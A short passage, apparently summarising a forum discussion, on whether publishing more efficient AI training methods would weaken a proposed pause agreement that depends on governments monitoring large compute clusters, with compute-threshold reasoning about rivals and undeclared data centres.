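Publishing better training methods would make matters worse. Plan A, a proposed agreement that backslashN discusses, would make advances in these methods public, assuming that governments could monitor every cluster large enough to use them dangerously. Another participant in the discussion concluded that secret projects would be easier than the plan assumed, and that a pause therefore could not last as long.

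Nesov was less pessimistic because the consequences depend on how much compute the most dangerous abilities require. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and methods have since become three times as efficient, a rival would still need 10^26 FLOP to match it, and more to match its successors. The rival would also need to know these methods, which Anthropic has not published.

Better methods make large runs more productive as well as small ones, so the countries with the most chips will probably still train the strongest models. Governments that exchanged notices about their largest runs could still see roughly how fast their rivals were moving. The notices would give them much less assurance that nobody was training a dangerous model in a small, undeclared data centre.
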